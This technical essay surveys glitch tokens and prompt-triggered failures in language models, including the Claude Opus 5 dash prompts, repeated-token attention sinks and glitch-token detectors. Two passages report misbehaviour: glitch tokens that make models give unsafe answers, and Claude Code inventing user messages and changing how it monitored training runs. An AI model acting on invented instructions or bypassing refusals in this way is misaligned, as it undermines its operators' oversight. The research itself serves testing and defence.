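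A wide range of ratios is a sign that a transplant could distort some tokens, but it does not show which ones or how often they will appear. The paper acknowledges that the rates also depend on features of each model that the measure leaves out.

A more direct check is to run the finished model on sample prompts and record the probability of every new token at each position. Suppose a token's probability reaches a limit q at fewer than a share δ of the positions. If real use resembles the sample, the chance that the token appears in an answer of T tokens is at most

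1 − (1 − q)^T + δT

For a 256-token answer, setting both q and δ to 0.0001 gives a maximum of about 5 percent. With q at 0.01, the maximum is above 92 percent even if δ is zero, so this seemingly strict limit guarantees almost nothing. Verifying a share as small as 0.0001 requires checking tens of thousands of positions. The prompts must also be varied, since the fine-tuned models behaved well on one kind of prompt and badly on another.

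Developers can also reject any new token that isn't on an approved list. This would block an unexpected extra entry, but not a legitimate token that the transplant distorts.

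## Three dashes and Claude Opus 5: failures without an unusual token

A model can also go wrong on text made up entirely of common tokens. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Willison, 2026). Three days later, users on X began to post the model's strange replies to messages containing a row of dashes. The model sometimes wrote a short story, a technical specification or a message from an imaginary user, instead of asking what the user wanted.

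*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes the best-known version of the prompt, the words "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line. Asking for a story or a maths proof "below" made the model write one, although the proofs were poor. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) collects several hundred replies to variants of the prompt. One reply was a request to rewrite a story about a duck in a darker style, which a user would write, not an assistant.

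### What the delimiter tests measured

The one systematic study comes from a hobbyist's blog, Austin's Nerdy Things (2026). The blogger made 649 calls to Opus 5 through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and another 720 through Anthropic's own interface. The Bedrock calls had no system prompt, the standing instructions that most developers put before a conversation. One test of 72 calls compared short messages:

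| Message | Mean reply, in tokens | Did it trigger the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| "##" | 1,849 | yes |
| ten hyphens | 1,399 | yes |
| "---" | 1,326 | yes |
| three underscores | 666 | yes |
| three equals signs | 464 | yes |
| three asterisks | 254 | yes |
| the HTML tag for a line, a vertical bar, three dots, "1." or ">" | 84 to 223 | no |
| "--" | 96 | no |
| "-" | 91 | no |
| "hi" | 34 | no |

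These means are rough because each message had only about five calls. Ten identical calls with "---" produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens, so one long reply could raise a mean by almost 1,000 tokens. The gap between "---" and "--" is probably real, but the order of the messages within the top group may not be.

The results only partly support the blogger's conclusion that the trigger is Markdown, a notation for formatting text in which "##" starts a heading and "---" draws a line. Three equals signs triggered the effect, although they have no function in Markdown unless they stand under a line of text. The effect also didn't occur with ">", which starts a quotation, or "1.", which starts a list. The strings that worked may simply be ones that often separate the parts of a document.

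On Anthropic's interface, the blogger sent "---" with different system prompts and with the model's reasoning on or off:

| Condition | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
| One line describing a chat with a user | 0 of 24 |

When the model reasoned but had no system prompt, 10 of 12 replies were still documents. A system prompt describing a chat was enough to stop this. Most chatbots have such a prompt, so the problem mainly affects developers who call the model directly.

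### Why under-training is an unlikely cause

Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Opus 5. The label is doubtful because their definition covers only single vocabulary entries, and "See the below" and a dash are almost certainly several tokens. Hruss called them "glitch text". Hruss reports no repetition, spelling or counting test, and Tang and colleagues did not test any Claude model.

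"##" and "---" are also among the most common strings in Markdown files, so a model trained on web pages and code must have seen them very often. The failures don't depend on one token either. The first reports on X were about dashes with spaces between them, which a tokenizer would probably split differently from "---". Pollak's newsletter also carried the essay, and in a reply to a reader there, Nicholls reported similar behaviour with "can you express this in your own words?" and with the name "Claude" followed by a colon.

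Opus 5 also seems to read the dashes correctly. In one of the blogger's runs, the model's reasoning appeared in the visible reply. The model wrote that the message was empty and drafted a suitable two-sentence answer within 1,488 characters. It then looped, writing "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, along with many other one-word lines, before giving the answer it had drafted.

None of this proves that the tokens are stable, because even a common token can be unstable, as ".[" seems to be in GPT-2. A repetition test would help. If Opus 5 can copy "---" exactly in an ordinary request with no system prompt, but still writes documents when it receives "---" alone, the token itself is not at fault.

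### Leaked templates and leaked conversations

Chat software uses a format called the chat template, which puts special tokens around each message to mark who wrote it and where it ends. As a comment under a post by Young explains, a base model can continue any text, including a user's, and these tokens normally keep a chatbot from doing so. Some of Opus 5's replies began mid-word or mid-sentence, which suggested that pieces of the template were appearing in the output.

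To test this, the blogger sent three dashes and the line "layout: post", the start of a settings header, which many blogging programs expect at the top of a page. Some replies began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories", which turned "post" into "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". The blogger rejected the idea that these were leaked pieces of a template, because a leaked piece would not fit the user's last word so well.

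The test rules out only one kind of template fault. The software could still have failed to mark the end of the user's message, and the model would then have continued it in just this way. Another result makes this less likely. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies said that the message seemed to have been cut off, but a settings header that was also cut off mid-word, "title: The Carto", led to replies that continued the header. If every message had lacked its end marker, the model should have continued the plain sentence too.

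The effect also appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's interface, so a fault in one company's software is unlikely to be the cause. However, both services may use the same template.

Some users, and at first Hruss, suspected that Opus 5 was showing them other people's conversations. Nicholls could not disprove this but thought it extremely unlikely, because the supposed users wrote in Claude's typical style, with phrases such as "load-bearing". Many replies contained details of Nicholls's own life, which the chat software had supplied from saved notes.

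The replies also repeated themes. Of 160 early replies in the blogger's tests, 14 had a word such as "cartographer" in the first line, and Nicholls received a story called "The Cartographer's Daughter". Such repetition is more typical of one model's writing than of messages from many people.

### Losing track of whose turn it is

The remaining explanation is that Opus 5 sometimes fails to detect the end of the user's message and continues the message as a base model would. One of the first users to report the problem on X had already suggested this.

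Answers to follow-up questions support this explanation. When Hruss asked Opus 5 why it had written a strange reply, its answers consistently attributed the text to the user. Nicholls got the same result. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this mistake is informative because it attributes the model's own text to the other speaker.

The blogger found two runs in which this happened within a single reply. In one, Opus 5 wrote a message from a user learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother. The message broke off after "Am I". The model then produced a marker that normally opens its hidden reasoning, discussed how the user might have meant to finish the question, and gave advice on the dough. Such markers appeared in about 1 percent of all replies.

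Turn-boundary errors can also occur without a strange prompt. Young reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes invented user messages while it monitored training runs on its own. It labelled each message as coming from a human and then followed it, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs.

The system prompt result fits this explanation, since describing a chat makes it clearer that the dashes are a complete message. But the prompt could also work by making a request for clarification seem more appropriate, whatever caused the documents.

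The document counts probably include both replies that continue the user's last word and complete short stories. The continuations show that the model missed the end of the user's message, but a model that writes a story may have recognised the end and guessed that the user wanted creative writing. The blogger does not say how many of the 7 to 10 documents in each set of 12 were continuations, so the rate of true turn-boundary errors may be much lower.

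### How far to trust the results

Opus 5, the model under study, ran the blogger's tests and drafted the analysis, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed. The review led the blogger to withdraw two findings. The raw replies and test programs are public, so others can check them, but the study is a single day's work by a hobbyist.

Most conditions had only 12 calls, and some had fewer. A result of 9 in 12 is compatible with a true rate between 43 and 95 percent, and 0 in 24 with a rate of up to 14 percent. These ranges do not overlap, so the benefit of describing a chat is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. Later tests on Anthropic's interface showed that reasoning did not fix the problem without a system prompt, although four earlier calls on Bedrock with the highest reasoning setting had suggested that it did.

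The write-up is also careless in places. It reports that Opus 5 completed the title "The Cartographer of" with a word for something missing or unfinished in all 12 samples, but it lists only 11 such words and later gives the figure as 10 of 12. The later count may be lower because it used a stricter word list.

On Anthropic's interface, 10.7 percent of calls ended in a refusal. The title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" produced a refusal in all 12 calls. Removing the number or replacing the cartographer with a blacksmith eliminated the refusals. "Maintenance Log 447:" by itself caused four refusals. The interface counted between 45 and 70 output tokens for some almost blank replies, so a safety filter had apparently withheld text that the model had already written. This failure also depends on a combination of ordinary words, but it seems to come from the filter.

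Other users had mixed success. One reader of Hruss's post failed to reproduce the effect in more than 30 attempts in Anthropic's chat app, but succeeded through the developer interface. Another reproduced it about 70 percent of the time. A third compared accounts with the same subscription and concluded that some could not produce the behaviour at all, perhaps because Anthropic sent their messages to different systems. The type of dash also mattered, as one reader succeeded only after switching to a different one. The two dashes now look identical on the published page.

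After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5 and suspected that Anthropic had fixed it. Anthropic had made no public comment when Nicholls wrote, so outsiders don't know what caused the effect or whether or how Anthropic fixed it.

### Opus 4.8, Fable and what the models share

Hruss reports that the prompt also seems to work on Opus 4.8, the previous version. Nicholls found the effect largely confined to Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and by August it was easier to trigger in Opus 4.8. The reader whose attempt in the chat app failed also reproduced the effect in Fable, another Anthropic model. Nobody in these discussions gives a rate for Opus 4.8 or Fable, so the reports show only that the effect probably isn't unique to Opus 5.

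These models could share a vocabulary, a base model, a chat template or parts of their post-training. If the vocabulary is responsible, the failures should follow particular tokens, and different wording should avoid them. If post-training is responsible, models with similar post-training should mishandle many kinds of unfinished text, even if their vocabularies differ. The variety of prompts that trigger the failure in Opus 5 makes post-training, or something more general about chat models, the more likely cause. A reader of Pollak's newsletter recalled that some of the earliest chat models also invented a question when given none.

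The content of the replies may be another clue. Many of the imaginary users were in a mental health crisis, which led one reader of Hruss's post to suspect that the model was drawing on conversations from its safety training. Hruss replied that people are more likely to post replies about a crisis than replies about recipes, but still thought the crisis replies were more common than one would expect. For Nicholls, the saved notes are a simpler explanation, since they describe research on AI and delusions.

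A tester could first check whether the three models share a vocabulary. Anthropic's API reports the number of tokens in each request, and two models that give the same counts for thousands of varied strings probably use the same tokenizer. The tester could then send each model the same set of unfinished messages a few hundred times, with identical settings. If the models have different vocabularies but fail on the same kinds of message, a shared vocabulary cannot explain the failures.

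Open models would allow a better experiment. A researcher could send "---" with the correct template to two models that have the same vocabulary but different post-training. Sending it again without the marker at the end of the user's message would show what a template fault looks like. If the replies resembled those of Opus 5 only when the marker was missing, a template fault would again become a more plausible explanation.

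### Repeating one word until the model loses its place

Models can also fail when they repeat a single word many times. Asked to repeat the word "poem" over and over, some models do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines the network's internals and traces this failure to how models recognise the start of a text.

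In an attention layer, each position collects information from itself and earlier positions, using weights that add up to 1. Many models give a large share of this weight to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink seems to give the model somewhere to put attention it does not need elsewhere, and it helps the model write fluently.

Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token. In one of the next layers, one or two neurons respond to the mark and make the token's hidden state extremely large, which attracts attention in all later layers.

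In the first step in Llama 2, each token tends to attend to tokens other than itself, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. Its output therefore differs from that of later tokens.

A long run of one word defeats this method. Let a(j) be the weight on position j, and c(j) the vector that this position contributes:

output = Σ a(j) c(j)

In the first layer, c(j) depends only on the token, not on its position. If every token is "poem", all the contributions are the same vector c. Since the weights add up to 1, the output is also c, as it would be for a single "poem" at the start of a text.

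A real prompt has other words before the repetitions. Suppose there are k of them, and each gets r times as much weight as one repeated token. After n repetitions, the earlier words have this share of the total weight:

share = k · r / (k · r + n)

With 3 earlier words and r = 50, their share is 99 percent after one repetition, 60 percent after 100, 13 percent after 1,000 and under 4 percent after 4,000. The last "poem" gradually becomes indistinguishable from a first token. The model then gives it a huge hidden state, and it becomes another attention sink. Yona and colleagues prove that this convergence occurs throughout the network as the number of repetitions grows without limit.

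They found similar neurons in four models:

| Model | Repetitions needed | Neurons involved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

When the researchers set the output of these neurons to zero to test their role, the hidden states shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones. A less drastic repair keeps the neuron's normal response to the first token but holds it at an ordinary level for all other tokens. In the published examples, the repaired model kept repeating the word. Scores on five standard tests changed by less than 2 points in the three models they checked.

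The mechanism transfers between models with different vocabularies, since Llama 3 and Mistral do not use Llama 2's. Llama 1 and Llama 2 share a vocabulary, yet one needs more than twice as many repetitions as the other. The choice of word also matters, because repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create a sink in Llama 2. Yona and colleagues do not know why. They also found that the first layer marks the first token by elimination only in Llama 2, so the other models must mark it in some other way.

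In both cases, the model seems to track its position in the text incorrectly. The Llama models treat a repeated word as the beginning of the text, and Opus 5 apparently treats a finished message as unfinished. Attention sinks are unlikely to explain the Opus 5 failures directly, because a single "##" is enough to cause them, while the Llama and Mistral models needed hundreds or thousands of repetitions. Checking this would require access to Opus 5's neurons, which Anthropic does not give to outsiders.

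## How to test many models for unstable tokens, and why the counts disagree

Published counts of unstable tokens differ much more than the models do. Land and Bartolo's confirmed cases range from 0.02 percent of the vocabulary in GPT-NeoX to 1.6 percent in Qwen1.5 32B, while Tang and colleagues report 11.86 to 19.50 percent in ten models. The gap is just as wide between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which are closely related and share a vocabulary.

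### What each test counts as a failure

The high counts come from GlitchQuiz, a testing framework from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the repetition, spelling and length tasks of Li and colleagues, and like them it counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails even one task. The model must repeat the token's bytes exactly and spell it by listing every character in order.

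A third group used a single repetition request. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat "Can you repeat the token" followed by the token, for all 32,000 entries. The results for the two Llama generations are:

| Model | Test | Unstable tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | probability always below 1%, top 2% of suspects | 556 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | repetition, whole vocabulary | 11,733 | 9.1% |
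| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 | 17.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | three tasks, with solved examples | about 1,800 to 2,300 | 6 to 7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | one repetition request, no examples | 6,425 | 20.1% |

Spelling and counting account for nearly half of the 22,026, and models find these tasks hard with ordinary tokens too. *The "spelling miracle"* quotes researchers who find it curious that models can spell at all, since they aren't given the characters inside a token during training.

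Tang and colleagues disagree that the length task mainly measures a general weakness, because at least 80 to 88 percent of each vocabulary passes it. They conclude that failures must depend largely on the token. But a model that miscounted one ordinary word in ten would also pass on 90 percent of its vocabulary. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to compare suspicious tokens with ordinary ones of the same length and script.

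Removing both tasks still leaves 11,733 failures, 21 times Land and Bartolo's count. They tested only a shortlist that excluded incomplete and unreachable tokens, but this probably explains little of the gap. Llama 3.1 has only 1,224 incomplete tokens, and the shortlist for OLMo missed just 16 failures.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the prompts and the pass mark. Land and Bartolo show the model the token many times and accept a probability of 1 percent at any of nine positions. In GlitchQuiz, the model sees the token once and must write it correctly.

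The wording of the prompt matters a lot. On Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues found about three times as many failures with one task as Li and colleagues found with three tasks. Li and colleagues' prompts include solved examples that make the request clearer, so many of the extra failures may be ordinary tokens that the model altered or wrapped in other text.

### Ten models under the same test

Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks on all ten models with the same settings and limited each answer to 64 tokens. They used each model's official chat template and switched off reasoning in the Qwen models. Reasoning would probably have reduced the spelling and length failures, since the models could have listed the letters before answering.

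The table divides each total by the first task that a token failed, in the order repetition, spelling, length:

| Model | Vocabulary | Repetition | Spelling, not repetition | Length only | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 4,846 | 5,447 | 22,026 | 17.17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 3,439 | 2,390 | 15,878 | 12.38% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 | 11,688 | 13,135 | 48,287 | 18.42% |
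| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 7,820 | 6,485 | 36,045 | 13.75% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 248,320 | 18,444 | 8,700 | 8,117 | 35,261 | 14.20% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 248,320 | 17,377 | 7,188 | 6,475 | 31,040 | 12.50% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6,822 | 5,745 | 29,451 | 11.86% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 4,822 | 3,418 | 20,444 | 13.20% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 | 4,858 | 4,442 | 20,426 | 15.80% |
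| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 3,058 | 1,342 | 1,840 | 6,240 | 19.50% |

Tokens that fail only the length task make up 15 to 29 percent of the totals. Without the spelling and length tasks, the models differ less, with repetition failures between 6.8 and 9.6 percent of the vocabulary. Mistral has the highest share with or without those tasks, although its vocabulary is by far the smallest, so a large vocabulary alone does not produce a high rate.

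Three pairs share a vocabulary, which makes their counts easier to compare. In each pair, the second model has fewer failures:

| Pair | Fewer failures in total | Repetition | Spelling, not repetition | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 6,148 | 1,684 | 1,407 | 3,057 |
| Gemma 4 E4B and 31B | 12,242 | 1,724 | 3,868 | 6,650 |
| Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.8 27B | 1,589 | 493 | 366 | 730 |

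Tests find far fewer unstable tokens in larger models, but these models are mainly better at counting and spelling, and only slightly better at copying a token. Tokens that fail only the length task account for half of the difference between the Llama models and more than half of the difference between the Gemma models. Llama 3.1 70B has 56 percent fewer of these tokens than the 8B model, but only 14 percent fewer repetition failures. For Gemma, the figures are 51 and 7 percent.

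The two Qwen models have the same number of parameters, so the 5 percent drop comes from something else that Alibaba changed between versions. It could be the training data, the post-training or both.

These counts do not show whether the same tokens fail in both models of a pair, which can only be determined by comparing the lists of tokens. All 15,878 tokens that fail in Llama 3.1 70B may be among the 22,026 that fail in the 8B model, or none of them may be. Random sets of these sizes would share about 2,700 tokens. The drop of 1,589 between the Qwen versions could mean that 1,589 tokens became stable and nothing else changed, or that 10,000 became stable and 8,411 others began to fail.

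### GlitchProber: looking for unusual activations

Testing every entry takes a long time, so several groups have built detectors that first narrow down the candidates. GlitchHunter does this using clusters of embeddings, and GlitchProber uses activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers while processing a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues compared these activations in Llama 2 7B Chat for tokens that passed and failed their repetition test. The two groups differed in how the model distributed its attention and in the intermediate values of its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The differences were largest in the later layers, from 19 to 31 of the model's 32. The detector works as follows:

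1. It picks 10 percent of the vocabulary at random and runs the repetition test on those tokens.
2. It records the attention weights and feed-forward values for each of them in a range of later layers, 19 to 28 in Llama 2.
3. It compresses each token's record to 75 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the records vary most.
4. It trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the tokens that failed from those that passed.
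5. It runs every remaining token through the model once and classifies it. If the classifier suspects a token, the detector runs the repetition test and reports the token only if it fails.

On two A100 graphics processors, this took 43 to 141 minutes for each of five models. Testing every token took 10 to 60 hours, and GlitchHunter took 64 to 825 minutes.

GlitchProber's precision was 100 percent, meaning that every token it reported was a real glitch token, because its last step discards any token that the model can repeat. Recall, the share of all glitch tokens that a detector finds, is more informative. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 64.47 percent for GlitchProber and 26.52 percent for GlitchHunter. Li and colleagues had reported 63 percent for GlitchHunter on a different set of models, so its recall depends strongly on the models or the test.

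Two details make GlitchProber's own score uncertain. The first is that the published figures do not fit together. The paper gives an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With perfect precision and an average recall of 64.47 percent, the average F1 score cannot exceed 0.78. An F1 score of 0.86 would require a recall of about 75 percent. Second, Zhang and colleagues describe the exhaustive search as using paraphrasing, spelling and length tasks, while the detector learns only from the repetition task. If they used that search as the answer key, some tokens that GlitchProber missed may have failed only the other tasks.

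GlitchProber is useful for finding examples in a new model, but like GlitchHunter it misses too many glitch tokens to measure overlap.

### GlitchMiner: looking for hesitation

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that when a model copies a string, its next-token prediction should be nearly certain if it has learned the token and less certain if it has not. It measures this uncertainty by H, the entropy of the next-token probabilities. H is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, and log 8, or about 2.08, when eight tokens each have a probability of 1/8.

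To avoid trying every token, GlitchMiner uses a gradient, which describes how the entropy would change if the token's input embedding moved slightly. For a nearby token with the embedding e′, the estimate is

H(e′) ≈ H(e) + gradient · (e′ − e)

Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 0), an entropy of 1.2 and the gradient (0.5, 2). A neighbour at (1.2, 0.1) has an estimated entropy of 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.5, while a neighbour at (0.9, −0.2) has an estimated entropy of 0.75. The search tries the first neighbour because its estimate is higher, measures its real entropy and continues from there. A repetition test then confirms the candidates.

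The method could find tokens that the embedding methods miss, because it does not assume that glitch tokens form clusters or have short vectors. In experiments on ten models from five families, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods.

High entropy doesn't reveal every unstable token, though, because a model can give a wrong answer with high probability. When asked for " SolidGoldMagikarp", the base model code-davinci-002 divided probability between "disperse" and "distribute", and its probabilities imply an entropy of at least 1.1. After post-training, text-davinci-002 gave "disperse" a probability near 1, so its entropy was close to 0. Both models fail on the token, but a search for high entropy would flag it only in the base model. Comparing a base model with its chat version by entropy alone could therefore wrongly suggest that post-training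 had fixed the token.

### The "Secret Dictionary": reading the output table

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a score that does not require running the model at all. It uses only the output embeddings. Singular value decomposition breaks this table W into a set of directions, with a number S(k) for the strength of each one:

W = U S Vᵀ

The score of a token v adds up its share in all the directions, weighted by their strength:

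score(v) = Σ S(k) · |U(v, k)|

Tokens with low scores are suspicious, and Miyashita flags those more than two standard deviations below the average. This cutoff flags 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss-120b (4.9 percent of its vocabulary), 5,543 in Gemma 2 2B (2.2 percent) and 5,885 in Qwen2.5 1.5B (3.9 percent).

These numbers are counts of candidates, not of tokens shown to be unstable. In a bell curve, 2.3 percent of values lie below such a cutoff, so the method would flag thousands of tokens even in a large vocabulary with no faults. Gemma's share is about what a bell curve would produce. Miyashita acknowledges that the cutoff is a rule of thumb and that nobody has yet compared the candidates with tokens known to fail.

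The score is also closer to older indicators than it looks. The product S(k) · U(v, k) is the component of the token's output embedding in direction k, so the score is the sum of the components' absolute sizes. An embedding with components 3 and 4 has a length of 5 and a score of 7, while one with components 5 and 0 has the same length and a score of 5. The score is never smaller than the length, and doubling every component doubles both. The score can therefore miss an absent token whose output embedding has a normal length but an unusual direction, the kind that Land and Bartolo's method is designed to find.

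In gpt-oss, the candidates with the lowest scores, around 0.63, are reserved entries. Many Chinese lottery and gambling phrases follow at about 0.87, compared with an average of 9.95. Chinese and Japanese users had already reported one of these phrases as a glitch token. In Gemma, the lowest-scoring candidates are mostly single characters and control codes. In Qwen, they include Thai words and "ForCanBeConvertedToF", a longer version of a string that fails in several models with related vocabularies.

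The low scores of the spam phrases in gpt-oss come from the output table, while the earlier finding that such tokens have some of the model's longest vectors concerns the input embeddings. No row can be longer than its table's largest value of S, which is 21.76 for the output table, so the vectors with lengths above 200 must be input embeddings. If the same phrases are on both lists, gpt-oss has very long vectors for reading them and very short ones for writing them. Someone who inspected only one table would misjudge how the model treats these tokens.

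### Testing a model through its interface

For closed models, testers can see only the answers, which rules out most of the detectors:

| Method | What it needs | Works with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | embeddings and answers | no |
| GlitchProber | activations and answers | no |
| GlitchMiner | gradients, probabilities and answers | no |
| Miyashita's score | output embeddings | no |
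| GlitchQuiz | answers | yes |
| garak's glitch probe | answers | yes |

In this setting, GlitchQuiz needs 600,000 requests to test a vocabulary of 200,000 entries with one wording of each task, and the tester also needs a published vocabulary. The paper that introduced GlitchQuiz claims that the method detects more glitch tokens than earlier ones.

The same paper reports that glitch tokens can make models give unsafe answers, and that this effect transfers between model families, tokenizers and commercial systems. The researchers notified nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the effect transfers between tokenizers, faulty vocabulary entries are unlikely to be the whole cause, and strange text in general may weaken a model's refusals. Equally strange strings made of well-trained tokens would be a suitable control for testing this.

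garak, an open-source program that scans language models for known weaknesses, includes a much smaller test. It asks the model to repeat strings such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " Leilan" and counts a failure when the model doesn't. A reduced version uses 100 strings. Both are off by default.

Many of the strings come from GPT-2's vocabulary, so the probe works best on models with the same tokenizer. If a model with a newer tokenizer passes, this mostly shows it can copy unusual names. Testing such a model for unstable tokens requires a list drawn from its own vocabulary.

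### What a comparison of two models can show

A test of transfer should begin with what the two models share, because the same result means different things for different pairs:

| | Same training data or weights | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Same vocabulary | GPT-NeoX and Pythia. Most severe failures should recur. Differences point to size, random starting values or training settings. | Pythia and OLMo. Shared failures suggest strings that are rare in both collections. |
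| Different vocabulary | One model before and after a vocabulary transplant. Failures that follow the string in spite of new tokens point to the text itself. | Qwen2.5 and Mistral-Nemo. Only strings and kinds of failure are comparable, not token numbers. |

Few real pairs of models fit one cell exactly. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, for example, differ in size and probably also in details of their training. It helps to add a third model that differs from one of the two in a single respect.

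### A protocol for measuring transfer

The following procedure combines the controls from the studies so far. It works through an interface if the tester knows the vocabularies:

1. Find tokens that fail in model A and test them again with new prompts. Some failed the first time only because of the wording. Keep those that fail again.
2. Tokenize the whole prompt for each model and check that the string is a single token there. A space, tab or quotation mark in front can change the split, as it does for "$PostalCodesNL". If the string is several tokens in model B, record it separately.
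3. Match each suspect with an ordinary token of the same length, script and type. A long variable name needs another long variable name as its partner, with a leading space if the suspect has one.
4. Add a version of each suspect that reaches the model as different tokens. With an open model, the tester can keep the text the same and supply other token numbers. With a closed model, a space or hyphen inside the string has to do, although this also changes the text slightly.
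5. Use several prompts. The path search in GlitchPatch offers four useful forms of the repetition task: copy the string, extract it from a sentence, recall it from a label, or choose it from a list. Send only one string per request so that a failure cannot affect the next one.
6. Repeat each request, and decide beforehand how many failures make a token unstable. Run both models with the same settings and record their exact versions, because a provider can change a model between runs.
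7. Ask separately what the string means or which words it brings to mind. This can show whether the model misreads the token or only fails to write it.

In an invented example, a tester takes 200 tokens that fail in model A and finds that 90 of them (45 percent) also fail in model B, compared with 20 of 200 matched ordinary tokens (10 percent). The difference of 35 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the tester splits the same 200 strings into other tokens, only 25 fail in B, so most of the failures depend on how the tokenizer splits the string.

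Running each of four prompts three times on the 600 strings takes 7,200 requests per model, compared with 600,000 for GlitchQuiz on a large vocabulary. However, this smaller test does not estimate how many unstable tokens the model has in total.

The tester also needs an upper reference point for the 45 percent, which comes from repeating the whole experiment on model A with fresh prompts. If model A then fails on only 80 percent of the suspects, we can't reasonably expect another model to reach 100 percent. Without this check, the tester could mistake an unreliable test for a lack of transfer.

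If both models have the same vocabulary and the tester has tested all of it, the overlap between the two lists can be compared with chance, as for the Llama 2 pair. The simple formula used there sets the bar too low when both models struggle with the same type of string. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 entries, of which 2,000 are long variable names:

| Type of token | Entries | Fail in A | Fail in B | Shared by chance |
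|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long variable names | 2,000 | 250 | 200 | 25.0 |
| All others | 48,000 | 150 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the two types | 50,000 | 400 | 300 | 25.3 |
| Whole vocabulary, ignoring type | 50,000 | 400 | 300 | 2.4 |

If the two models share 25 failures, that is ten times the number the simple formula predicts by chance. Calculating chance separately for each type shows that the models' shared difficulty with long variable names is enough to explain the overlap.

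## What repairing a token shows about its cause

Repairing a token can also test what causes the failure. If a model fails on a string as one token but handles the same string split into other tokens, the string alone cannot be the cause. Jang and colleagues used this reasoning for pairs of incomplete tokens, and Tang and colleagues applied it to entire vocabularies. Their method, GlitchPatch, replaces unstable tokens in the input without changing the model.

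If a model does better when text is split into different tokens, that does not prove it learned the old tokens badly, because the old split may have hidden something the task requires. Llama 3.1's tokenizer, for example, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. *Broken Tokens?* reports that grouping the digits from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, raised the 8B model's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Groups of three digits are ordinary tokens, so the gain probably came from aligning the digits by place value.

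### How well models read unusual cuts

Repairing a token by splitting it works only if models can read unusual cuts. *Broken Tokens?* tested this on 20 benchmarks by splitting the tokens of the whole prompt, either at random or into single characters. The models kept these shares of their normal scores:

| Model | Random cut | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
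| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

A repair changes only one token in a prompt, so it should cost much less.

Tolerance for oddly cut words appears during instruction tuning. When questions were cut into characters, base models answered with garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 90.8 percent of oddly cut words, and the tuned version 92.0 percent. Neither version could reliably tell an oddly cut word from a misspelled one (48.2 and 55.8 percent correct, where guessing would give 50). The models apparently recognise the word but treat the cut as a typing error.

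This could limit repairs, because the repetition prompt in that experiment included an instruction to correct typos. The model must repeat a product name such as "fortawesome" exactly, but it may change the spelling if it treats the name as a misspelling.

### Why deleting a merge rule breaks other words

The most direct repair is to delete the merge rule that creates an unstable token, so that the tokenizer leaves its parts separate. Tang and colleagues did this for all the unstable tokens in two models at once and repeated their repetition, spelling and length tests:

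| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Unstable share of vocabulary before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Unstable share of vocabulary after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

Normal tokens far outnumber unstable ones, so the deletion broke more tokens than it fixed. In Llama, it fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300.

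The fragment "rastructure" is unstable in Qwen3.8, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails on the word.

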